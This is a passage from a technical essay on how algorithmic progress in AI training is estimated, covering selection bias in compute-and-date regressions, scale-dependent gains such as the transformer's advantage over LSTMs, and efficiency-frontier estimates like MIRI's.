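True progress is the same in every row. The bias is lopsided because a positive $k$ shrinks the denominator, and the fitted rate grows without limit as $k$ approaches $a$. If $k$ is below about −8.3, the fit would show methods getting worse over time. A sample with efficient followers can therefore produce very high estimates, while the opposite bias produces unremarkable ones that people are unlikely to question.

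### Errors in compute figures

Random errors in compute figures bias the estimate in the same direction as a positive $k$, even when quality is unrelated to size. Suppose the recorded value of $x$ equals the true value plus a random error. The reliability of the figures, $\lambda$, is the share of the variation in recorded compute among models of the same date that comes from real differences. In a large sample whose average compute grows by $g$ a year, the fitted slope is $\lambda a$ and the fitted yearly gain is $c + (1-\lambda)a g$. A $k$ of $(1-\lambda)a$ would cause the same bias.

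With the values from the example, $k = 0$ and a reliability of 0.8, the slope is 8 and the yearly gain is 6.2, which gives 6-fold progress a year instead of 3.2-fold. A reliability of 0.8 isn't especially bad. If models of the same date typically differ by one OOM, it corresponds to a typical error of half an OOM, or about a factor of three. Random error in the scores makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

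Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "in practice we often don't know the training compute". Some errors in the compute figures are also not random. If both followers in the example had ordinary recipes but had used 3.2 times as much compute as their developers reported, they would have scored 26 and 37. The table would look the same, so no analysis of it could distinguish an efficient recipe from unreported compute.

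Ho points out that analysts usually count only a distilled model's own training compute and leave out that of the larger "teacher" model that produced its training data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense when measuring catch-up progress, but it inflates estimates of frontier progress.

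### A general proof

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, proves a more general version of this result for the 2024 estimate. He drops the assumption of Ho and colleagues that all models of the same date use their data equally well. Instead he adds a term $\varepsilon_D$ for differences between developers, and then simplifies the equation by assuming that parameters are effectively unlimited and that the irreducible loss is about zero:

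$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon_D.$$

Ho and colleagues' regression leaves out the last term, so if $\varepsilon_D$ is correlated with dataset size, the regression attributes part of its effect to $\ln D$. Whitfill expects such a correlation because labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in smaller experiments.

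His theorem assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data lowers the loss, and that methods have improved. It also requires the fitted exponent to be positive ($k < a$), so the link between dataset size and quality cannot be too negative. Under these assumptions, the estimated rate of progress is too low if dataset size and latent quality have a positive covariance, and too high if the covariance is negative.

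His proof also gives the size of the bias. Let $\rho$ be the amount by which $\varepsilon_D$ rises, among models of the same date, when $\ln D$ rises by one, and let $h$ be the yearly growth of $\ln D$ in the sample. In a large sample, the fitted coefficients are

$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+\rho), \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta_{\text{year}} - \beta\rho h.$$

These are the formulas from the five-model example, with $\beta$ for $a$, $-\beta\rho$ for $k$ and $h$ for $g$. Whitfill's version is more general because quality needs only to be correlated with size, not to follow an exact line.

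His true rate is slightly different, though. He defines $\varepsilon_D$ as what remains after fitting a time trend to the quality of all the sampled models, so the rate describes the average recipe in the sample. If efficient followers made up a growing share of the sample, average quality would rise, and under his definition that rise would be algorithmic progress even if frontier recipes did not improve.

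Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of the bias. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because strong data engineering tends to come with other kinds of know-how. For the opposite case, he imagines that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and cares only about releasing the leading model. Anthropic could then take the lead with a modest dataset and would have no reason to scale further.

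To gauge the size of the bias, Whitfill simulated it using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true growth rate of effective data to 45% a year, about half their estimate, and ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of correlations between dataset size and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated growth of only 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%, close to the 90% implied by the preprint's coefficients. A moderate negative correlation could therefore explain the published figure even if true progress were half as fast. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously because they depend on how much he let quality vary, which he chose himself.

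### Is the estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill also tries to estimate the bias in the real data. In controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale, $\beta$ is around 0.37, a value he takes from Hoffmann and colleagues and a 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues. The 2024 regression of algorithmic progress gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, he suggests that it may be overstated by a factor of about nine, though he calls this "very much a first-pass argument".

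The calculation corrects only the denominator, $\hat\beta$. According to Whitfill's proof, selection bias that lowers $\hat\beta$ also raises $\hat\beta_{\text{year}}$, unless datasets didn't grow over the period. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04 and we corrected both coefficients, the true rate of progress would be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. The two simulation results above imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, the full correction would mean that models' data efficiency had fallen by more than half every year, which is absurd.

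Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap, at least within Whitfill's simplified equation. Much of it more likely comes from the preferred regression leaving out the floor, since a fit without one gives smaller exponents even when there is no selection. But leaving out the floor shrinks both coefficients in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio stays about the same. To the extent that the missing floor explains the gap, the estimated rate needs no correction. The factor of nine would be right only if something had distorted the exponent without changing the date coefficient.

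The theorem still holds despite this objection, and even a little selection can matter. In the simulation where the apparent rate doubled, the fitted exponent was only about a quarter below its true value.

Later authors have repeated the factor of nine in different forms. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho writes that growth rates might be as much as nine times slower than in his paper, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Gundlach and colleagues, right after giving the 22,000-fold total gain, write that the correction may reduce estimated progress "by about an order of magnitude". A reader could easily take this to mean a total gain of 2,200-fold, which would lower the yearly gain only from 3.0-fold to 2.4-fold. A growth rate nine times slower would instead reduce the total gain over nine years to about 3-fold and lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than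 six years. A 3-fold total is hard to reconcile with the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured even at very small scale.

Ho calls the rebuttal devastating but still thinks that progress is several-fold a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. One of his reasons is that different approaches all yield fast progress, which he doubts is a coincidence. But the approaches he compares could share a bias, because they all use data on released models. If released followers tend to be unusually well made, every approach would overstate frontier progress.

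The uncorrected estimate is still in use. Tadepalli uses the preprint's 8.4-month figure with its original interval, and treats the figure's closeness to an estimate from inference prices as a sign that the two measurements agree. The interval comes from resampling the same models, so it doesn't account for any bias the samples share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the response of capability to training compute from similar fits, and treats it as the best measured of its four inputs.

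### Evidence on the sign of $k$

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to a direct check. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and regresses the logit of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against compute, with separate terms for three release periods and for each major developer. The developer terms capture part of latent quality. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft, which specialised in small models, 60.5 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also differed widely. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

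Mertens and colleagues then compared each developer's efficiency with the size of its models relative to others of the same period. Developers whose models were ten times larger scored 6.6 points lower on efficiency, on a scale where DeepSeek has 2.3 and Microsoft 60.5. This is consistent with a positive $k$, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. A comparison of the best-scoring models of the first and last periods is also consistent with a positive $k$. GPT-4.5, from the last period, was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B, from the first, was relative to Meta's.

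This evidence is weaker than it looks, because overstating a model's compute makes it appear inefficient, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a rough outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When the team dropped all the proprietary models with figures from that site, the top model of the last period became DeepSeek V3, and its model-specific term was still lower than Llama 2 70B's, though by less. So the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 alone, but two or three large models are limited evidence.

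The same regression gives very different estimates of progress depending on the sample. Mertens and colleagues report that shared algorithmic progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, but their coefficients for three smaller samples imply very different gains.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds gained per OOM of compute | Gain from first to last period |
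|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The standard errors are large, and the gains of 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. But the larger half shows the pattern from the algebra, a low compute slope together with very fast progress. A positive $k$ among large models would produce this pattern, and so would less accurate compute figures, since compute estimates are roughest for the big proprietary models. Extra compute may also have raised scores less at the top of the scale. The regression isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

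Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress in two ways that handle quality differently. An ordinary regression gave 20-fold a year (interval 7-fold to 40-fold). Their main method took the compute slope from families of models built with the same recipe and gave 6-fold (2-fold to 50-fold). If followers' quality accounted for the whole difference and frontier compute grew 4.1-fold a year, $k$ would be about a quarter of the compute slope. This calculation is rough because the intervals overlap heavily and the slope varies between families.

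*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion by the researchers who ran an earlier study of image classifiers, gives a reason to expect the opposite sign. It argues that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, so there is little incentive to use small budgets efficiently. Small models would then be inefficient for their date, and an analyst would overestimate the importance of compute. This may well have been true of image classifiers and of the small research models in Ho and colleagues' sample. Since then, companies have begun to sell small models, which gives them a much stronger incentive to make those models good. It's possible that $k$ was negative in the older data and is positive now, in which case the 2024 estimate would be too slow and the recent ones too fast. The available data can't confirm this.

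Fitting the upper edge of the data reduces the influence of poorly made models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimated a score that only a small share of models exceed on each of six benchmarks. A boundary fitted to earlier models still described later releases on four of the six, with a coverage error below 2%. On mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising. Taken at face value, the best score available for a given amount of pre-training compute barely changed on most of the benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a severalfold gain each year. One possible reason is that scores near a benchmark's ceiling have little room to rise. An upper boundary also doesn't remove the bias from followers. If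 the best small models are better made than the best large ones, the boundary is too flat for the same reason as the pooled fit.

### How to find the sign directly

The researchers in the image-classifier discussion also said that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help their analysis substantially. More such models would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't remove the bias, because there is usually a reason a model's compute is unusual. A small model from 2026 may be small because its developer found an efficient recipe, or because the developer had little money and copied an old one. Removing the bias would require models whose size is unrelated to the quality of their recipes.

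Whitfill suggests two ways to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Researchers could run an experiment that assigns compute or algorithms at random, or they could use an instrument, which is something that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting how good its algorithms are. A late delivery of chips might qualify as an instrument if the lab didn't use the delay to improve its algorithms.

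The five-model example suggests a simpler test. A developer could train a model with the year-1 frontier recipe and a tenth of the original compute. In the example, this model would score 21. If released followers of the same date and size score 26, they have better recipes and $k$ is positive. If they also score 21, $k$ is zero, and if they score 16, it is negative. The comparison would need several followers, because a single one could be unusually good or bad. It would also need a separate record of any teacher's compute.

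Scaling down costs much less than training an old recipe at today's scale, which nobody has paid to do. But if recipes designed for large runs do badly at small scale, the scaled-down model would score too low, and ordinary followers would look unusually good. A developer could check for this by training both the frontier recipe and a follower's recipe at two or three sizes to see whether the advantage of one over the other changes with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists something very similar, efficiency estimates at multiple scales, as the ideal new data for its own calculation. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI about whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, also conclude that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

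## Why does the rate depend on the size of the models compared?

Using a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress means assuming that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Under this assumption, a method that halves the compute needed for a small research model also halves it for the largest run. Ho and colleagues build this into their equation, in which a year of progress multiplies a model's parameters and data by the same factors whatever its size. Forecasters make the same assumption. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially, and gives both the same yearly gain from better methods.

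If some methods save more at larger scale, there is no single rate to estimate, even from a sample without the selection effects that Whitfill describes.

### One method at two scales

Suppose an old method scores 6 points for every tenfold increase in compute above $10^{15}$ FLOP, and a new method scores 8. A new-method model trained with $10^{18}$ FLOP scores 24, and the old method needs $10^{19}$ FLOP to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. A new-method model trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP scores 48, which the old method reaches only at $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the same new method gives a gain of 100.

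Now suppose a sample contains three old-method models with $10^{16}$, $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP, and three new-method models of the same sizes from four years later. A regression on compute and date gives a compute slope of 7, halfway between the two true slopes, and a gain of 4 points at fixed compute over the four years. The fitted compute requirement therefore falls 3.7-fold in that time, a halving time of 25 months.

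If the three later models are 10,000 times larger, the fitted slope is still 7 but the gain at fixed compute is 8 points. The compute requirement appears to fall 14-fold, which gives a halving time of 13 months. Both cases involve the same single discovery, but the measured rate doubles because the later models are larger.

### Retraining old and new methods

Testing whether real methods behave like this requires training old and new ones under the same conditions. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers when they measured the 44-fold fall in compute between 2012 and 2019. They mostly kept the settings suggested with the public code, and calculated each network's compute as the product of operations per image, images per pass through the data, and passes needed.

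The net gain depends on both the number of passes and the operations per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so its net gain was 4.3-fold. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass.

Controlled retraining avoids several problems with regressions on released models. The experimenters count the compute themselves, so they don't depend on developers' reports. All the networks learn from the same images, and none learns from a teacher model whose compute goes uncounted. The comparison doesn't need a compute slope, because every network reaches the same accuracy.

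The results of retraining still depend on how the models are tuned and on which training recipes are public. Many of the networks Hernandez and Brown trained initially reached AlexNet's accuracy in exactly the 31st pass through the training data, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) dropped tenfold. Smoothing the learning rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They smoothed it for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule.

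A single accuracy target also can't show whether the rate changes with scale. Hernandez and Brown therefore repeated the measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. *AI and efficiency* quotes a summary of their work that gives a halving time of 17 months at that accuracy and 16 months at AlexNet's, so the target made little difference for image classifiers. Progress was faster in translation. The transformer beat seq2seq, an LSTM-based system from three years earlier, with 61 times less training compute, which is a halving about every six months.

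Regression gives a faster rate than retraining even for images. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of about 9 months from released classifiers. They suggest that retraining misses some gains, such as better software libraries for running standard operations on chips. The gap could also come from their sample or the form of their equation.

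### Small gains from most components

Gundlach and colleagues applied controlled retraining to language models. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, but it was the lowest that all the altered models could reach.

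| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalizing values before each layer | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 or 1.87 |

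The two values for the optimizer come from different parts of the paper, which its authors have revised without making all the numbers agree.

The gains also don't multiply. When the team reverted four components together to build a transformer like the 2017 original, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference in compute, but the measured difference was only 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. The team attributes this to components suiting the designs they came with, so that removing one from a modern model does more damage than going back to a complete older design.

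Even these small-scale figures are uncertain. Another passage of the revised paper gives 6.3 measured and 16.7 predicted for the LSTM comparison. The totals come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 5.9 for the LSTM comparison and 2.7 for the four components. Still, all of the measured totals are below 10, far from 22,000.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also found a modest combined gain, about 3.5-fold, from three techniques on a larger model with 165 million parameters. One of the three was FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time without changing the number of operations, so the saving in training compute alone may be smaller.

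Gundlach and colleagues then added three improvements that they had not tested, using estimates from other papers. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives 76-fold. The team had found that multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect, so 76 could be too high even if each estimate is right.

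### LSTMs and transformers

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was different, because the gain grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. For each architecture they tuned the learning rate at 11 sizes, and they fitted

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the assumed irreducible loss and $C$ the training compute. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The four newer components barely changed the exponent, while the change of architecture raised it by a third.

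To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM must reach the same loss. Setting the two fitted curves equal gives a compute-equivalent gain of

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_L} C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1},$$

where the subscripts stand for LSTM and transformer. With the exponents for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, the power of $C$ is about 0.33, so the gain doubles whenever compute grows about eightfold. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

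The team measured a 7.9-fold gain at the easy loss threshold of 5.3 and a 29-fold gain at a harder one. They extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at the compute developers used in 2017. The 61-fold gain in translation is similar in size and comes from real systems of that period, which makes the extrapolation more believable, although the task and the measure of quality differ.

The fitted constants can also be used to calculate the gain at other scales:

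| Training compute of the 2017-style transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 14 |
| $10^{18}$ | 62 |
| $10^{20}$ | 280 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1,300 |
| $10^{24}$ | 5,800 |

At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer in the experiments used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The first row lies within the range of the experiments, and the others are extrapolations.

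### Explaining a gain of thousands

Gundlach and colleagues found another gain that depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models and less data than the 2022 law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Taking the 2022 law as correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers wasted by following the 2020 law. Their formula gives a 1.2-fold gain from switching at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and about 46-fold at $10^{25}$.

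To estimate the total gain, they use $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP as the compute budget of 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's advice, a 3.7-fold gain to the better division of compute, and a 2.6-fold gain to scale-independent improvements. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger. Better data and improvements missing from the experiments might explain the gap.

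The total depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments therefore show that gains in the thousands are plausible, but they can't independently confirm the figure of 22,000. The abstract still gives an earlier estimate of 6,930-fold.

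*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of the paper to compare progress with and without growth in compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the historical growth in compute, but about every 13 months at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the arrival of the transformer.

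### Progress relative to what?

When gains grow with scale, the rate of progress also depends on the method one compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all trained with the same recipe but each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold, so progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

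The growth in the gain over LSTMs follows from the power law above. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a gain proportional to $C^{0.33}$ grows by a factor of $4.1^{0.33}$, or about 1.6, each year.

Ho and colleagues' sample mixes the two architectures, and its later models are mostly larger transformers. They estimated a separate gain for the transformer, about 7-fold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, but their equation gave both architectures the same exponents, so it couldn't represent an advantage that grows with scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the date terms absorbed much of the transformer's gain at large sizes, making it look like steady yearly progress. Ho and colleagues anticipated part of this, writing that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively.

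If a sample contained only transformers, their better scaling would appear in the compute slope, and the date term would measure only later progress. In the example with two methods, a regression on new-method models alone gives a slope of 8 and no yearly progress. Estimates from samples starting in 2012 and 2020 can therefore disagree even if neither sample is biased.

A developer with a fixed budget gains less from scale-dependent methods. On these estimates, algorithmic progress at around $10^{16}$ FLOP could have been only about 20-fold in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give. A forecast that applies the frontier's rate to small developers will overstate how quickly they catch up.

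### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Extrapolating from the largest of these runs to the 2023 budget spans almost five orders of magnitude, and a straight line on a logarithmic plot may not stay straight that far. The confidence intervals on the exponents are narrow, at most ±0.001, but they cover only the fit to the measured points.

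The LSTM may also be undertuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their tests, a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size, and adding dropout, a standard safeguard against memorizing the training data, raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. But better settings at each scale could narrow its gap with the transformer. Similarly, stochastic gradient descent was considered far worse than newer optimizers on transformers until researchers found settings that shrank the difference.

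Earlier findings on the exponents are mixed. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little between several translation architectures, including one that combined LSTM and transformer parts. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech, which supports Gundlach's result with a different kind of data.

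The estimates taken from other papers are weaker still. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain rises with compute. The two estimates are inconsistent, but if either is right, even more of the historical gain depends on scale.

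Better data might have the opposite pattern. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps small runs but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering works best. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they measured loss on a single collection of web text, which can't reveal improvements that help with other tasks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with public recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On a reading they call naive, their result attributes most progress between 2019 and 2024 to better data. If data did matter that much, a decomposition based mainly on architecture would miss a large part of the progress.

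### Did scaling shape the methods?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past progress favoured large runs but offers another explanation. Developers were scaling up, so they looked for methods that worked at scale. If compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small runs, as academic groups do to some extent now.

The paper uses two simple equations to show how scale dependence could limit progress. In the usual model, capability is $A \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the methods and $T$ is training compute, so better methods help at any scale. In an extreme scale-dependent model, capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$. Better methods help only while $A$ is below $T$, and with compute fixed, capability can never exceed $T^2$. If methods favour scale by nature, a halt in compute growth would eventually halt progress, but if they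 favour scale because of what developers chose to look for, researchers could look for other kinds of methods.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations, because nobody has observed a large research effort working for years on fixed compute. The incentive is plausible, but Josephson's survey suggests that redirecting the search could mean missing the largest gains, which came from the transformer and its derivatives. These made up nearly all the scale-dependent advances he found. He also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

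Whichever explanation is right, the historical rate comes from a period when compute was growing quickly. It applies to a developer with fixed compute only if the gains didn't depend on scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict, or if researchers would have found equally good methods for small runs, which nobody has tested.

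## What happens if only the cheapest model at each capability level counts?

A regression on compute and date uses every model in the sample. An analyst can instead fix a capability level and keep only the models that reach it with less training compute than any model before them. These models form the efficiency frontier, and a line through them measures catch-up progress directly, without relying on the compute slope, which efficient followers distort. But only a few models determine each line, so an error in one of them carries over to the estimated rate.

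### Matching three older models

Ho and colleagues tried a direct comparison in an appendix to their preprint. They chose Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher as reference models, found models with roughly the same loss, and fitted a line to those models' compute by date.

| Reference model | Loss of the matching models | Halving time (months) | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
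| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so these rows describe nearly the same level of performance, yet one halving time is two and a half times the other. The range for Gopher is also wide, spanning 0.45, while the team estimates that a year of better methods lowers loss by only about 0.1. Two models at opposite ends of that range are treated as equal, although they are more than four years of progress apart.

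Ho and colleagues don't rely on these figures, because the rate depends on the reference model and few later models have known training compute. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues ran a similar check on benchmark scores in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and they called the method "quite unreliable".

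### How the MIRI estimate works

MIRI made this method the main analysis in its post of 24 December 2025. Aaron Scher, a researcher on its technical governance team, took training compute from Epoch AI's database, where staff label each figure by how confident they are in it. He kept the figures labeled "Confident" or "Likely". For capability he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculated at the time by averaging ten benchmark scores.

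The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 20 points, and list all models that score at least that much.
2. Start with the earliest model on the list. At 20 points this is GPT-4, which scores 21.5.
3. Move forward in time and keep a model only if it used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the kept models' compute against their release dates. The slope is the rate in OOM a year.
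5. Repeat for every fifth point from 5 to 65, and average the slopes.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 9 |
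| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6-fold | 0 |

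At 65 points only one model is on the line, so there is no slope.

Scher chose the weights. He generally cares more about higher capability levels, and he gave low thresholds less weight because developers rarely build or test weak models any more. The weighted mean is 1.76 OOM a year, or 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, with a halving time of about two months. The median slope is 1.21 OOM a year, or 16-fold, with a halving time of about three months. His estimate for the coming year, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

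### What the average depends on

The 45-point threshold has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the weighted total. Without it, the mean falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. If the 25-point threshold is also removed, the mean is 17-fold, almost the same as the median.

The rate of 30,000-fold a year is also an extrapolation from a short period. The fitted 45-point line falls by about 330-fold over 205 days. Short periods tend to give high rates because part of a follower's saving is a one-time gain from copying what the first model showed to be possible. A one-time tenfold saving multiplies the annual rate by about 3 when spread over two years, and by about 50 when spread over seven months. Three lines in the table cover more than two years, and they give 9-fold, 11-fold and 16-fold a year. They are also at low thresholds, though, so the longer period may not be the only reason their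 rates are lower.

The lines are also not independent. Those for 15, 20 and 25 points all end on 15 July 2025, and those for 30, 35, 40 and 45 points all end on 10 September 2025. Each group most likely ends with a single model that used very little compute. If so, two models set the end of seven of the nine lines that carry any weight, and an error in either model's compute figure would change several slopes at once.

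Scher repeated the analysis with other samples:

| Sample | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and likely compute figures (main result) | 57-fold | 16-fold |
| Confident compute figures only | 47-fold | 13-fold |
| All compute figures | 55-fold | 70-fold |
| Main sample without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 44-fold | 16-fold |
| Models from July 2024 onwards | 71-fold | 17-fold |

He ran the last of these, which leaves out the older models, because some of their AAII scores are estimates whose origin Artificial Analysis doesn't explain. A reader had objected that the early parts of the lines therefore depend on an unknown source. Leaving out these models hardly changes the median.

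Adding the less certain compute figures raises the median from 16-fold to 70-fold, mainly because of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI puts its compute at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative". With Grok 4 included, the 60-point line falls by 8.2 OOM a year, more than 100-million-fold. The dates and compute figures match a line through three models: Grok 4 in July 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 27 days later with a hundredth of the compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in late September with slightly less than gpt-oss-120b. At 50 points the rate is $2.65 \times 10^{16}$-fold a year.

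The lines for 50, 55, 60 and 65 points all start with Grok 4, which produces four outliers. A median usually withstands one outlier, but these four shift it. The weighted mean barely changes because those thresholds have no weight.

### Errors in the cheapest models

Many of the compute figures are outside estimates, and selecting the model with the least compute at each capability level favours figures that are too low. A model whose compute is underestimated tenfold will almost certainly be selected, while one whose compute is overestimated tenfold will be left out unless it was the first to reach the threshold.

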